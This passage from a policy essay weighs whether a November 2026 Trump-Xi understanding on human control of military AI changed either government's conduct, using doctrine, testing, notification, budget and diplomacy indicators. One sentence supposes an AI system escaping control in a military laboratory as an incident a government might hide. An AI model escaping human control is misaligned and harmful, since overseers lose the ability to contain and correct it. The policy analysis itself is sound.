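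This record partly supports Bessent, because chip disputes have not stopped the two governments from making statements about human control. But it also suggests that those statements don't create goodwill in the rest of the relationship. Restraint on chips could have been a costly signal, but the United States sent nearly the opposite signal just before the meeting. On 28 November, nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

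Trump's speech to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries on 19 November limits what might follow from the understanding. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that required care, but that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Xi chaired the session, so Chinese officials heard this on the same day that he and Trump discussed human control of AI.

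Trump did not strictly contradict himself, because an informal understanding between two presidents isn't global regulation. But he made it less likely that the United States would accept inspectors, an international agency or a treaty. If the understanding changes American conduct, it will probably do so through orders to US forces, and China could not easily check those orders. China has also been inconsistent, since Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI but his government abstained when the UN committee urged negotiations on autonomous weapons.

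### What would show an effect

A change in a government's conduct would be evidence that the statement had an effect only if it came after the statement and differed from what the government had already planned. The evidence would be more convincing if the government had to give something up and if the rival could see the change.

| Area | What would count | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
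| Doctrine | A new rule on who must approve which military actions | None known from Shenzhen. The American directive dates from 2012 and 2023 |
| Testing | An exchange of methods for testing advanced models | Bessent expected one, but neither side has announced it |
| Notifications | One government warns the other about an AI incident | A channel agreed in September, with no known use |
| Budgets | Less money for weapons designed to work without human approval | No known cut |
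| Diplomacy | A changed vote or proposal | The United States still opposed binding rules in Geneva |

Nine days is too short for the Shenzhen understanding to have changed a military budget or a doctrine, so most of these gaps aren't yet evidence of failure. Diplomacy could have changed faster, because the CCW conference was still in session when Trump and Xi met. Their delegations could have proposed Bessent's sentence to the other 126 parties, but neither is known to have done so. The United States did settle for a two-year process with an open outcome, after asking for five years and a non-binding text, but bargaining under the consensus rule is enough to explain that concession without the Shenzhen understanding.

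Higher spending on autonomous systems, such as the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for 2026, doesn't prove that human control is weakening, because a drone that navigates by itself may still need a person's permission to fire. Published doctrine can overstate human control, because a government can issue a rule and make exceptions in secret. In November 2024, a year after the United Kingdom endorsed the Political Declaration, the British defense ministry issued detailed rules for the safe use of AI. The timing is consistent with the declaration having influenced the rules, but the ministry had been working on such a policy since at least 2022.

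Notifications are harder to fake over time, because a government that hides a serious incident may be found out later. But setting up a channel doesn't show that anyone will use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defense ministry declined the US defense secretary's request for a call. The most informative test would be an incident that embarrassed the government reporting it, such as an AI system escaping control in one of its military laboratories. Reporting this promptly would give a rival useful information about the government's weaknesses, which a hostile government would be reluctant to do.

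The September dialogue is easier to check because the White House gave it a deadline. Neither AsiaOne nor Global Times reports a session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two sides might start with something relatively easy to show results and build trust. He had farm trade in mind, but officials in the AI dialogue could start the same way if they meet. In Kydd's model, a step this easy reveals little. To reveal more, an exchange of test methods would have to include something each side would rather keep to itself.

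Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even one sentence on military AI in a joint text from that meeting would at least settle which of Bessent's three versions China accepts.
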